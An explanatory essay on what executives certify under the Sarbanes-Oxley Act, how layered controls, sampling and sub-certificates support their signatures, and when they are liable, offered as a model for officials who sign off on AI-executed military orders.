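# Sarbanes-Oxley executive certification as a model for officials who approve AI-executed military orders

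## What do executives certify under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a 2002 United States federal law on corporate accounting. It requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate for each annual and quarterly report the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. A large company's report condenses millions of sales, payments, loans and estimates that thousands of employees have recorded. The law holds the two executives responsible for the report even though they have checked almost none of these entries and could not check them all even if they did nothing else.

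A military official who approves an AI-executed order, one that AI systems then plan in detail and carry out, would face a similar difficulty. Suppose the systems act only on orders that carry the official's cryptographic signature, a code computed from the text of the order with a secret key that only the official controls. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the official's key signed the order and that nobody has changed the text since. The signature does not show whether the official understood what the systems would go on to do. Blind signing means using such a signature to approve an instruction whose content or consequences the signer has no practical way to check. Executives have been in a comparable position for more than twenty years, so there is a record to examine.

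Two frauds did the most to bring about the Act. Enron, an energy trading company, had kept debts out of its accounts through partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Two months later, its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told a House committee that he had known of no arrangement meant to hide liabilities. WorldCom, a telephone company, disclosed in June 2002 that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which made losses look like profits. When its former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, later stood trial, he also claimed that he had not known. This claim is hard to refute because the head of a large company really does not see most of its bookkeeping. The SEC had proposed its own certification rule in mid-June 2002, but the Act became law on 30 July, before the SEC had adopted that rule. Section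 302 of the Act specified what officers must certify and gave the SEC thirty days to put the requirement into effect.

### The certificate under Section 302

The first version of the certificate appeared in the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). The present wording dates from the following year and the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003). Each officer signs a separate copy. Without its legal cross-references, the text comes to this:

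1. I have reviewed this report.
2. Based on my knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading.
3. Based on my knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information in the report fairly present, in all material respects, the company's finances: its condition, its results and its cash flows.
4. The other certifying officer and I are responsible for the company's disclosure controls and for its internal control over financial reporting. We designed both, or had others design them under our supervision. We have evaluated the disclosure controls and have given our conclusions in the report on how effective they were at the end of the period. We have also disclosed any change during the latest quarter that has materially affected internal control over financial reporting, or is reasonably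 likely to.
5. Going by our most recent evaluation of internal control over financial reporting, we have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant deficiencies and material weaknesses that are reasonably likely to harm the company's ability to report its finances. We have also told them of any fraud, large or small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in that control.

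An internal control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as a second approval for a large payment or a monthly reconciliation of the company's cash records with the bank's. Disclosure controls are procedures meant to ensure that information the company must report reaches the people who sign in time. This includes information from outside accounting, such as news of a lawsuit or a failed product. A material weakness is a control failing serious enough that the company might not prevent or catch a significant misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less serious but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the accounts.

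The words "based on my knowledge", known as the knowledge qualifier, appear in only two places: the statement that the report contains no material untruth, and the statement that it fairly presents the company's finances. Congress put them there itself, in the text of Section 302 that now stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. An officer who signs these two statements does not promise that the figures are right. She declares that, so far as she knows, they are. If a distant subsidiary has been inventing customers and no word of it has reached headquarters, the report is false, and what she certified about it may still be true. (In 2023 a federal appeals court went so far as to treat the qualifier as a sign that the officer was giving an opinion.)

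The rest of the certificate has no such qualifier. The officer states outright that she reviewed the report, evaluated the disclosure controls, and told the auditors about any known fraud. These statements are mostly about her own conduct, so she can hardly plead ignorance. The qualifier therefore covers roughly what an honest signer can't know first-hand about the whole company, but not what she did or is responsible for.

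That division also addresses the Enron defence. An executive who says that nobody told her has already certified, without qualification, that she is responsible for the procedures for informing her. Her claim may still be true, but she can now be asked what she did to make sure she would be told.

Even the unqualified statements leave the officers some leeway, part of which the SEC added deliberately. In the 2002 version, the officers certified that they "have designed" the disclosure controls, which few chief executives had literally done. The 2003 wording lets them say that others did the work under their supervision. Internal control over financial reporting need only provide reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. The statement about weaknesses is based on the officers' "most recent evaluation", so a shallow evaluation could leave them with little to report.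 In 2002 the SEC chose not to prescribe a procedure for evaluating disclosure controls and expected each company to develop one that suited its business. Much therefore depends on what counts as an evaluation, which the certificate does not define.

The SEC required officers to use the exact wording of the certification and forbade any change, even one that seemed inconsequential. A chief financial officer who has doubts must sign the standard text or refuse to sign, because she cannot add a reservation about one subsidiary or extend the knowledge qualifier to the statements about controls.

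The SEC expected the signing itself to take little time. Federal agencies must estimate the paperwork that a new rule will cause, and in 2002 the SEC estimated that certification would add five hours of work per issuer for each annual report by a foreign company, and the same for each report on the form that investment funds then used. It described the work as reading the report and "thinking critically" about it. For ordinary domestic companies, it kept the estimates it had submitted with its June proposal. The five-hour figure was a forecast, not a measurement of what executives do, but it gives a fair idea of what the regulator had in mind. Five hours is enough time to read a long document carefully, but not to check any appreciable part of the underlying transactions.

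### What "material" and "fairly present" mean

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For example, a company might report a pre-tax profit of $100 million. If the true profit is $99.7 million because a clerk mislaid invoices, the 0.3 percent error is almost certainly immaterial. If the company added $12 million to the year's profit by recording January's sales in December, the 12 percent error is almost certainly material.

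Between these cases, size alone does not determine whether an error is material. Accountants often start with a rule of thumb of 5 percent of profit, which SEC staff guidance from 1999 accepts only as a first step. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million when the true figure is $98 million, and its bank may call in its loans if profit falls below $99 million. The overstatement is only about 2 percent, but it hides the fact that the bank could call in the loans, which an investor would want to know.

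"Fairly present" is a wider standard than compliance with generally accepted accounting principles, the official American rulebook. The SEC deliberately left those principles out of this part of the certificate because it reasoned that Congress wanted assurance about the financial information as a whole. In the SEC's view, a fair presentation includes choosing suitable accounting policies, applying them properly, and disclosing whatever else investors need for a materially accurate and complete picture. Suppose that $40 million of the invented company's $100 million came from the sale of its old headquarters. The company might account for the sale correctly and still mislead investors by discussing the year's results as if its ordinary business had earned the whole sum. The SEC also added cash flows to the statement, though Section 302 does not mention them, since a company can report large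 profits while hardly any money comes in.

Both terms call for judgment. An officer can know every figure in the example and still have to decide whether $2 million matters.

### What Section 404 adds

Section 302 requires two executives to certify statements about controls every quarter. Section 404 requires management as a whole to give a fuller account once a year. Under the 2003 rules, management must use the annual report to acknowledge that it is responsible for internal control over financial reporting, assess whether that control was effective at the end of the year, and name the framework it used. COSO, a committee sponsored by several private-sector organisations, published the best-known framework in 1992. If management finds even one material weakness, the SEC's rules bar it from concluding that the company's internal control is effective and require it to disclose the weakness.

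The outside accounting firm that audits the financial statements must also give its own opinion, called the auditor's attestation, on what management has asserted about the controls. The 302 certificate has no equivalent, and the officers vouch for their own evaluation.

In 2003 the SEC estimated that management's evaluation and report would take an average of 383 hours per company per year over the first three years, with about $34,300 going to outside professionals. Some large companies seemed likely to need thousands of hours, and one respondent had told the SEC that its earlier estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100. These figures exclude the auditor's own work. The estimate for the certificate was five hours, so even the regulator seems to have expected the signature to take far less work than the evaluation that might justify it.

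Because of that expense, the attestation has never applied to every company. Between 2003 and 2009 the SEC repeatedly postponed Section 404 for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the attestation in the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012 it also exempted "emerging growth companies", a status that newly listed companies can hold for about five years unless they grow too large. In 2020 the SEC exempted more companies, mainly those with annual revenue under $100 million. These exemptions cover only the auditor's attestation. The managers of an exempt operating company must still assess and report on its controls, and its two officers must still sign the certificate. Section 404 does not apply to investment funds at all, but Section 302 does.

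More than half of the companies whose executives sign certificates don't need an outside opinion on their controls, but almost all of the invested money is in companies that have one. The SEC classifies companies mainly by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. According to its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), companies in the bottom class, which need no attestation, made up 51.9 percent of reporting companies in 2024. The top class, with a float of $700 million or more, made up 35.4 percent and held 98.8 percent of the total float.

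### The second certificate, under Section 906

Section 906 added another certification requirement, this one in the federal criminal code. The chief executive and chief financial officer must provide a written statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements. They must certify that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and that its information fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report commits a crime punishable by prison.

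The Section 906 statement has no knowledge qualifier, but prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report did not meet the requirements. An officer who unknowingly signs a false report therefore cannot be convicted under Section 906, much as the knowledge qualifier protects her under Section 302. Unlike Section 302, Section 906 allows the two officers to sign a single joint statement and requires a new one for an amended report only if the amendment contains financial statements.

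At first, some companies filed this second certificate openly with the report, and others sent it to the SEC as private correspondence. One respondent asked the SEC to keep the certificates confidential, fearing that plaintiffs would use them as a new basis for lawsuits. After talks with the Department of Justice, the SEC decided in 2003 that companies must attach them as public exhibits and keep the signed originals for five years. One reason it gave was to preserve evidence for a possible prosecution. A report filed without the certificate is incomplete, and the company has broken the law even if its figures are accurate.

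### Changes proposed in 2026

In May 2026 the SEC made two proposals that would affect how company reports are signed and checked. The first would let a company file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, alongside its annual report (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S*). The half-yearly report would need the same Section 302 and 906 certificates as quarterly reports do now (White & Case, *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*). Executives of a company that chose this option would sign for two reports a year instead of four, and each interim certificate would cover twice as long a period.

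The other proposal goes further and would remove the outside check at many companies. The SEC would raise the threshold for the top class from $700 million of public float to $2 billion, and a company would have to meet it two years in a row. Newly public companies could not enter the class for their first five years, up from one year now. All other companies would form a single lower class that does not need an auditor's attestation. The top class would shrink from 35.4 to 19.2 percent of companies, which would still hold about 93.5 percent of the total float. Management at the rest, some 81 percent, would still assess its own controls, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Transformative Capital Markets Reforms* notes. Their executives would therefore keep making the same unqualified statements about controls, but no accounting firm would have to give an opinion on those controls.

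The SEC bases its case on cost. It argues that the attestation weighs most heavily on smaller companies and that the burdens of being public have helped reduce the number of public companies. In 2004, 6,996 companies reported on the forms for domestic issuers, compared with 5,976 twenty years later. The SEC concedes that the attestation makes management's disclosures about controls more reliable and can reveal weaknesses that management missed or played down. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form. In his comment letter to the SEC, Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress designed the relief for emerging growth companies as a temporary on-ramp, whereas the SEC would make lighter treatment the permanent default for any company below the new threshold. He also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the authority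 to exempt so many companies.

His first objection is a strong one for anyone who wants to borrow the model. The officers' statements about their controls are the part of the certificate that is not limited to what the officers know, and at four in five companies no outsider would have to test those statements. But investors with most of their money in large companies would notice little change. In late November 2026, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) predicted that the SEC would issue final rules on its public-company reforms in early 2027, and warned that the rules might not outlast the current administration.

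## How can executives sign for figures they cannot check themselves?

The executives who sign the certificate rely on a chain of people and software, each of which checks a small part of the figures and takes the rest on trust. Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps reports first-quarter revenue of $400 million from 20,000 sales. One of those sales, at the end of March, was of twelve pumps to a distributor at $20,000 each, for a total of $240,000.

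### From the sale to the signature

A clerk enters the order into the company's accounting software. She checks that the customer, price and quantity match the signed contract, which she assumes is the whole deal. But suppose the salesman has also emailed the distributor a promise to take back any pumps it cannot resell. Accountants call such an undisclosed promise a side letter. The clerk has never seen the email, so she does not know that the company may not yet be able to count the full $240,000 as revenue.

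The software then compares the order with the warehouse's shipping record and the invoice, and records the revenue only if all three match. It can do this for all 20,000 sales, which no human reviewer could. But it only compares the company's own records with one another. If a warehouse worker marks the pumps as shipped on 31 March while they are still on the loading dock, the records match and the software records the sale in the wrong quarter.

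After the quarter ends, an accountant reconciles the company's records. She adds up what each customer owes and compares the total with the one in the general ledger, the company's master set of accounts. She also matches customers' payments against the bank's statements. These checks should reveal a sale that the software dropped or counted twice. The bank statement is especially useful because it comes from outside the company, so nobody in sales could have written it. But the distributor has ninety days to pay and has not paid yet, so there is no payment to match.

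Every control has an owner, a manager who has to make sure people carry it out. The manager who owns this reconciliation reads it, asks about any difference she can't explain, and signs it. She may also go through a list of large sales from the last week of the quarter, when salespeople are often under pressure to meet a target. She would find the pump sale there and could ask for the contract, which would look fine. She has to trust that the software put every large sale on her list. Some owners do much less. The accounting firm Deloitte, which advises companies on these programmes, describes managers' lack of ownership of their controls as a common problem in *Refocus your 302 certification programs lens*.

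Other controls protect the software itself. Access controls limit who can change a price or record a sale by hand. Change controls stop a programmer from putting new code into use until someone else has tested and approved it. Software that handles one sale correctly will handle every similar sale correctly unless someone alters it, so testers often test an automated check on a single transaction and rely on these controls for the rest. If the controls are weak, a successful test on one sale proves little about the other 19,999. Even strong controls only keep the program as its designers approved it, so if the designers misunderstood the accounting rule, the software will apply the same mistake to every sale.

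Management then has to find out whether these controls work, concentrating on "key controls", the ones it most needs in order to prevent or catch a material misstatement. KPMG (2018), another large accounting firm, surveyed its own staff about 59 clients and found an average of 329 key controls per company. A tester can question the person who performs a control, watch them perform it, inspect the resulting documents, or repeat the control and compare the results. Questioning gives the weakest evidence and repeating the control gives the strongest. Internal auditors, who are employees but do not work for the managers they check, do much of this testing. According to Protiviti (2023), a consulting firm that sells help with Sarbanes-Oxley work, internal audit departments spend 47 percent of their time on such work. They mostly test whether people followed the procedure, and would not normally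 call the distributor to ask what the salesman had promised.

Lower-level managers then sign sub-certificates, statements on which the chief executive and finance chief rely. The head of the pump division might state that her division's controls worked during the quarter and that she knows of no error in its figures. The earlier steps in the chain mostly involve people checking documents, but at this step the company starts to rely on what its managers say they know.

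A disclosure committee, usually a group of senior people from finance, legal and other departments, reads the draft report and considers whether anything is missing. The SEC recommended such committees in 2002 but did not require them. The pump company's committee might learn that a large customer had gone bankrupt in April and decide that investors needed to know. In Financial Executives International's *How Companies are Leveraging Their Disclosure Committees*, Rani Doyle of the accounting firm EY argues that these committees can give the two executives more confidence when they sign. That confidence is justified only if departments bring bad news to the committee, because it sees drafts and summaries and cannot examine individual sales.

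The outside auditor is better placed to find the side letter, though not in the first quarter. At the end of the year, the auditor selects individual sales, examines the shipping papers, and may write directly to customers to confirm what they owe. If the letter to the distributor also asked about the terms of the sale, the reply might reveal the promise to take back the pumps. But the auditor only reviews quarterly figures instead of auditing them, mainly by questioning management and comparing the results with those of earlier periods. The executives nevertheless sign the same certificate for a quarterly report as for an annual one.

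The Act tries to keep the auditor independent of the managers it checks. According to EY's *SOX at 20* (2022), the board's audit committee must approve in advance any other work the auditor does for the company, and certain key partners must rotate off the audit every five years. The auditor can still rely on management's evidence, and most companies in EY's survey of Sarbanes-Oxley programmes wanted their auditor to rely heavily on management's testing. This saves money and is reasonable when the testers are competent and objective, but part of the auditor's opinion then rests on the same samples as management's.

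The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors and publishes more than 150 inspection reports a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the possibility that the SEC or the PCAOB's new board is diluting the findings about the largest firms. If so, executives would have less reason to trust their auditor's work, because they usually have no other way of judging how good the auditor is.

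The audit committee consists of directors who are not managers. It hires the auditor and can question the auditor without management in the room. Under the certificate, officers must also report weaknesses and fraud to the committee. The committee mostly has to trust management and the auditor to tell it what matters.

Finally, the report reaches the chief executive and the finance chief. They can't verify the sale to the distributor, but they can judge whether $400 million is a plausible total. If revenue rose by 15 percent while the rest of the industry shrank and customers took longer to pay, a competent finance chief should want to know why. In an experiment reported in *Reporting Concerns About Earnings Quality*, Brazel, Lucianetti and Schaefer (2020) gave financial statements to corporate finance managers, including finance chiefs. When the statements contained red flags, the managers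 noticed them and became more concerned about earnings quality. So a senior executive's review can be a real check, at least when the problem is large enough to show in the totals. One sale of $240,000 is only 0.06 percent of the quarter's revenue, too little to notice. A hundred such sales would come to $24 million, or 6 percent, which could well be material but might still look like the result of a good quarter.

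### What "tested and effective" means

Management usually tests a sample before concluding that a control is effective. Suppose a supervisor at the pump company must compare every invoice with its contract before the invoice goes out. A tester picks 25 of the 20,000 invoices at random and finds that the supervisor checked all 25. She may still be skipping some of the others, but the sample limits how many.

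Let p be the share of invoices that she fails to check. The chance that she checked any one randomly chosen invoice is 1 − p, and the chance that she checked all n invoices in a sample is (1 − p)^n. If she skips a large share of them, a clean sample would take a lot of luck. The tester decides how much luck is too much to believe in, and calls that probability α. With α at 10 percent, he looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 10 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for p gives the upper bound on the failure rate:

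p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 25 clean items and an α of 0.10, this comes to 1 − 0.10^(1/25), or about 0.088. The tester can say with 90 percent confidence that the supervisor skips no more than 8.8 percent of invoices. At 95 percent confidence, the same sample gives a bound of 11.3 percent. If he finds that she skipped one of the 25, the bound at 90 percent confidence rises to about 14.7 percent. The bound falls slowly as the sample grows, and he would need 230 clean items to bring it down to 1 percent at 90 percent confidence.

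The 8.8 percent is an upper limit, not a best guess, since the supervisor may be checking every invoice. But the test will often pass a control that fails fairly regularly. If she skips 5 percent of invoices, a sample of 25 will still come out clean about 28 percent of the time. If a company had 329 key controls, the average in KPMG's survey, and each failed 5 percent of the time, about 91 would pass a test of 25 items per control.

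A skipped check does not usually let a mistake through. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 invoices contain a mistake and the supervisor finds every mistake in the invoices she checks. If she skips 8.8 percent of the invoices at random, she will miss about nine mistakes. Nine wrong invoices are unlikely to matter in revenue of $400 million.

The reassurance depends on the words "at random". If the supervisor skips only three invoices, because a friend in the sales department asked her to wave them through, her failure rate is far below 1 percent and the control will look excellent. A random sample of 25 has about one chance in 270 of including any of the three. Sampling is good at finding carelessness because carelessness is spread across many transactions, but it will probably miss a few deliberate frauds. If the tester sees only the supervisor's initials on each invoice, he can confirm only that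 she initialled them. He would have to compare some of the invoices with their contracts himself to find out whether she had read them.

Some controls operate too rarely for this calculation. A quarterly reconciliation happens only four times a year, so management cannot test 25 of them and has to rely more on whether the procedure makes sense and whether the person performing it is competent. "Effective" is a judgment based on many small tests of uneven strength. It means that management looked for weaknesses and found none serious enough to count as material. The company may still have a material weakness that it has not found or has not reported.

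### Why layers help and when they do not

Several mediocre checks in sequence can catch almost all errors. Suppose figures pass through four layers of review, each of which misses 30 percent of the errors that reach it. If the layers are independent, meaning that an error missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next, only about 0.8 percent of errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all four. About eight of every 1,000 errors would reach the report, compared with fifty if there were a single check that missed 5 percent. An executive could therefore have good reason to sign even if she had little confidence in any one layer.

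Now suppose that one error in ten is of a kind that all four layers miss because they all rely on the same report, and that the layers work as before on the other nine. The share that gets through is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or about 10.7 percent. Out of 1,000 errors, 107 now reach the published figures, and 100 of those are the shared kind. Most of the increase comes from the layers failing together. Each layer now misses 37 percent of all errors instead of 30, but four independent layers with that miss rate would let through only 1.9 percent.

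Adding more layers of the same sort would hardly help. With ten instead of four, 10 percent of errors would still get through. Giving one of the four layers a different source of evidence would help much more. If that layer also caught 70 percent of the shared errors, only about 3.7 percent of all errors would get through. These percentages are invented, and a real company would find it hard to measure its own, because an error that every layer misses is not recorded as an error. An executive who counts the layers beneath her is therefore likely to overestimate her protection.

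The clerk, the software, the control owner and the internal auditor all share the same error because they work from the contract on file, which is missing the side letter. If the outside auditor relies on the internal auditor's sample, so does the outside auditor. They can all work correctly and the revenue will still be wrong. Several checks that all depended on one AI system's output could fail together in the same way. To find the error, somebody has to get information from another source. The auditor might hear of the side letter from the distributor, warehouse staff might see the pumps come back in June, or a colleague of the salesman might speak up.

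### What sub-certificates add

Sub-certification could bring out what the colleague knows, because it involves asking people for information that may not be in any document. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certificates, and the SEC has given no substantive guidance on using them (Lynn 2022, *One More Anniversary*), so companies decide whether and how to use them.

Most companies in the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, appear to use sub-certifications. The Society and EY surveyed 102 companies in November and December 2025. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (July 2026) reports that 92 percent require one or more employees to sign every quarter. EY sells advice on corporate governance, so its recommendations for more training, broader questionnaires and specialised software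 deserve more suspicion than its counts. The members who answered may also take governance more seriously than average, in which case 92 percent is too high for public companies in general.

The survey gives reasons to doubt that a typical process would uncover the side letter. Finance departments provide sub-certificates at 96 percent of the companies, business unit heads at 81 percent, and sales departments at only 18 percent. Most signers are senior. Only 9 percent of companies regularly have manager-level staff sign, and half have control owners do so. At the pump company, the division head would probably sign a statement about the quarter's revenue, but the people who sit next to the salesman probably would not.

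The questions are also rather general. At 85 percent of the companies, signers have to acknowledge that they complied with the internal controls in their area. Forty-nine percent ask about undisclosed problems or events involving customers, suppliers and other business partners, which might prompt someone to mention the distributor. Only 3 percent ask whether anyone used AI to prepare the disclosure or the information behind it. Sixty-eight percent use one questionnaire for everyone, so the head of human resources gets the same questions as the head of a division. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, summarised an earlier survey of about 100 of the Society's members, in which just over 48 percent used a single form. The two groups of companies may differ too much to establish a trend, but there is no sign of a move towards tailored questions.

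At 44 percent of the companies, sub-certification runs separately from the disclosure committee, so the committee might not hear of a problem a manager reports unless someone in finance passes it on. Most companies send out the forms after the period has ended, and respondents most often said that signers have two weeks or less to return them. Waiting makes sense, since a manager can't vouch for a quarter that isn't over, but it leaves little time to investigate a worrying answer. About a third of the companies have no formal process for looking into a concern. Where a department is responsible for this, it is usually finance or accounting, which also prepared the figures.

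Many respondents said that sub-certification had never, or only infrequently, identified a concern that needed further work. The companies may have few problems, managers may fix problems before they have to sign, or managers may sign without looking. One respondent said the process can lead to follow-up conversations and edits to draft disclosures even when it produces no formal concern, which suggests that counting concerns somewhat understates its value. But a company that wants its sub-certificates to detect errors should still find the low number of concerns worrying, because a clean set of certificates gives the chief executive little new information if they are nearly always clean.

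A sub-certificate may also discourage someone else from reporting a fraud. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, ran an experiment about a subordinate who knows that a superior has committed fraud. In one version the superior had signed a sub-certificate, and in another there was none. The researchers also varied whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its reports with the SEC, and each participant saw only one combination. When the superior had signed, participants felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud, which partly explained why they were less inclined to report it.

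Lowe and colleagues had also expected participants to be less willing to report fraud after the filing, because management would seem less likely to investigate by then, but they found no such effect. Together with the result on sub-certification, this suggests that participants cared less about whether the financial report had already been filed than about whose responsibility the fraud seemed to be.

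The experiment measured what people said they would do, whereas a real employee would also have to consider their job and colleagues. It also didn't test whether having to sign would have deterred the superior from committing the fraud. Sub-certification could still be worthwhile if it prevents many frauds and silences a few witnesses. But the finding counts against treating the layers as independent. If the head of the pump division knows about the side letters and signs a statement that there are none, an accountant who has seen one of the emails may feel that the matter is the division head's responsibility and say nothing. The company may then lose its best chance of learning the truth.

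Lawyers who advise companies have warned for years against relying on sub-certificates alone. Stephen Poss, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, told Compliance Week that some executives believe they can sign as long as they have a stack of sub-certificates, but that "subcertifications are not a substitute for diligence and knowledge." In the same article, Jim DeLoach of Protiviti said that most companies did not do sub-certification effectively and that a chain of signatures was not substantive evidence for the assessment that Section 404 requires. He saw more value in a chain where the people who run each process assess whether their own controls are working. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* also warns that responsibility may end up lower down the company, or that nobody may know who holds it, although the Act was meant to keep it at the top.

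The argument for sub-certification also starts with responsibility. David Richards, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told Compliance Week that sub-certificates attach responsibility for a defined process to a specific person. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Asking Financial Professionals to 'Subcertify' Financial Data*, an Association for Financial Professionals survey found that nearly 80 percent of finance staff whose employers asked them to sign were highly or moderately concerned about their own liability, and 23 percent consulted a lawyer. They evidently took the form seriously. A manager who is worried about signing may check her figures more carefully, but she may also try to promise as little as possible.

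Sub-certificates also protect the two executives themselves. Lynn explains that the statements are evidence of what an executive believed when she signed. If twenty managers told her in writing that a report was right, a prosecutor will find it harder to prove that she knew it was false. This protection is legitimate when she had good reason to believe them. But clean certificates can help her in court even if the managers checked nothing, so her interest in collecting them differs somewhat from investors' interest in accurate figures. Lynn notes that specific statements protect her better than vague ones, which brings the two interests closer together.

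Specific statements are also more likely to reveal problems. FindLaw recommends tailoring each sub-certificate to what the signer knows first-hand and, in some cases, asking her to confirm particular facts instead of general conclusions. The pump company could ask its sales managers whether anyone on their teams had promised a customer something that is not in the contract. A manager who knows about the email would then have to disclose it or tell a direct lie. The head of finance could honestly sign the same statement without knowing about the email, so his signature would add no evidence beyond the contracts that everyone has already read. FindLaw also suggests that the chief executive ask, before she signs, what supports each statement in the report, who verified it, what could be wrong, and what is missing. If everyone who verified the revenue figure used the same file of contracts, she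 has had only one check on whether those contracts are complete, however many people signed.

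## When is an executive liable for a false certificate?

An executive who certifies a false report could go to prison or only lose a bonus, depending mostly on what she knew when she signed and what she had done to find out. The harshest penalties require proof that she lied. Investors and the SEC can win a fraud case by proving that she was reckless. The SEC may also be able to punish her for carelessness, though the courts have not settled this. She may have to repay a bonus even if she did nothing wrong.

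### Prison for knowing falsehood

An officer who gives the Section 906 certificate knowing that the report does not meet the law's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If she does so "willfully", the maximum rises to twenty years and $5 million, according to the statute's text in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. It isn't obvious what "willfully" adds, since the higher penalty also requires her to know that the report is defective. Criminal courts usually take the word to mean that a person knew her conduct was unlawful, but few executives who knowingly certify false accounts could believe that the law allows it.

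The first chief executive to face charges under the Act was Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a health-care company in Birmingham, Alabama. In March 2003 the SEC accused HealthSouth of overstating its earnings by at least $1.4 billion, and the company dismissed him. William Owens and Weston Smith, who had both served as its finance chief, pleaded guilty that month to crimes that included false certification. In the autumn a grand jury indicted Scrushy on 85 counts, three of them under Section 906's twenty-year provision. By the time the jury reached its verdict in June 2005, 36 counts of various kinds remained, and it acquitted him of them all. (Another jury later convicted him of bribery in a separate case.)

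The jurors did not necessarily find the certification charge weaker than the others. Lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* pointed out that it depended on the same question as the rest of the case, whether Scrushy knew about the fraud. Timothy Hoeffner called it "just another variation on the basic charge the CEO committed fraud," and Steven Smith thought jurors would have struggled to focus on it in a 37-page verdict form. Some of the lawyers expected that a similar charge against Ebbers, whom a jury had convicted over WorldCom, would have produced one more guilty verdict.

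If they were right, Section 906 did little to solve the problem that the Enron and WorldCom defences had posed. Prosecutors had Scrushy's signature and guilty pleas from his finance chiefs, but they still had to convince a jury that he knew about the fraud.

It is unclear how often prosecutors have used Section 906 since then. The HealthSouth pleas show that it can lead to convictions, at least when the officer confesses. A later federal indictment also included false certification, but of a crude kind: the certificate allegedly carried the name of a finance chief who had not signed it and was not doing the job. In both cases prosecutors also brought other charges of fraud or false reporting, so even a complete count of convictions would not show how many of the convicted executives would have gone free without Section 906.

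### Fraud and recklessness

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the main federal ban on securities fraud. Both the SEC and investors can sue under it, and they have to prove scienter, a guilty state of mind. Either knowledge or recklessness is enough. Federal appeals courts define recklessness as an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors. The defendant must have known of the danger, or it must have been so obvious that she had to be aware of it. Even inexcusable negligence is not enough. A finance chief who forgets to ask why a reconciliation is late has been negligent. If the bank has told her that an account in the company's books does not exist, and she signs the certificate anyway, she has probably been reckless.

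Since 1995, investors' complaints have also had to set out particular facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before the investors can demand any of the company's internal documents. The Sarbanes-Oxley certificate looked like a way to meet this requirement. If an officer had certified that she had reviewed the report and designed the controls, investors could argue that she must have known, or been reckless not to know, that the figures were wrong.

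A pension fund made this argument in *Garfield v. NDC Health Corporation* (2006), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. NDC Health sold software to doctors' practices through resellers. The fund accused it of channel stuffing, which means using discounts and easy credit to push more stock onto resellers than they can sell, so that the current quarter's revenue looks better at the expense of later quarters.

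The court held that a certificate is evidence of scienter only if the signer was severely reckless in certifying the accounts. Signing is severely reckless if glaring accounting irregularities or other "red flags" gave the signer reason to know, or should have made her suspect, that the accounts contained material misstatements. If a certificate alone were enough, the court reasoned, every accounting error at a public company would establish scienter, and the 1995 requirement would be worthless. This reasoning is sound, because the officers of every public company sign the same words, so the signature alone doesn't show whether they are honest.

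A red flag has to be very obvious to count against an executive. According to the fund, the amount that customers owed one NDC division had grown from $200,000 to almost $11 million in about eighteen months, while the whole company's revenue was about $116 million a quarter. The Eleventh Circuit found these numbers "somewhat alarming" but not in themselves untrue or misleading, and it upheld the dismissal of the case. By then NDC had announced that it would restate several years of results, but the fund could not benefit from this because it had appealed instead of adding the announcement to its complaint.

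The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, seems to be stricter still with investors. The words "should have suspected" in *Garfield* come close to describing negligence, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a negligence standard in a 2021 decision that FindLaw lists as *Davoli v. Costco Wholesale Corporation*. It said investors could not establish scienter by pointing to red flags and the officers' access to the facts, because that would amount to such a standard. It wanted evidence of deliberate recklessness, which includes wilful blindness, where a person deliberately avoids learning the truth.

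In June 2018, the retailer Costco's two top officers certified a quarterly report that gave assurances about the company's internal control. A more rigorous review before the annual report in October found that the control was not effective. When investors sued, the court thought it more plausible that Costco had not known this in June than that its officers had lied. It added that their certificates contributed "nothing substantial" to the evidence of intent. The investors could not recover anything in this lawsuit for the incorrect assurance.

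### Breaking the certification rule itself

The SEC can also sue an officer for violating Rule 13a-14, its rule implementing Section 302. Until 2016 it was uncertain whether an officer violated this rule by signing a false certificate, or only by failing to provide one.

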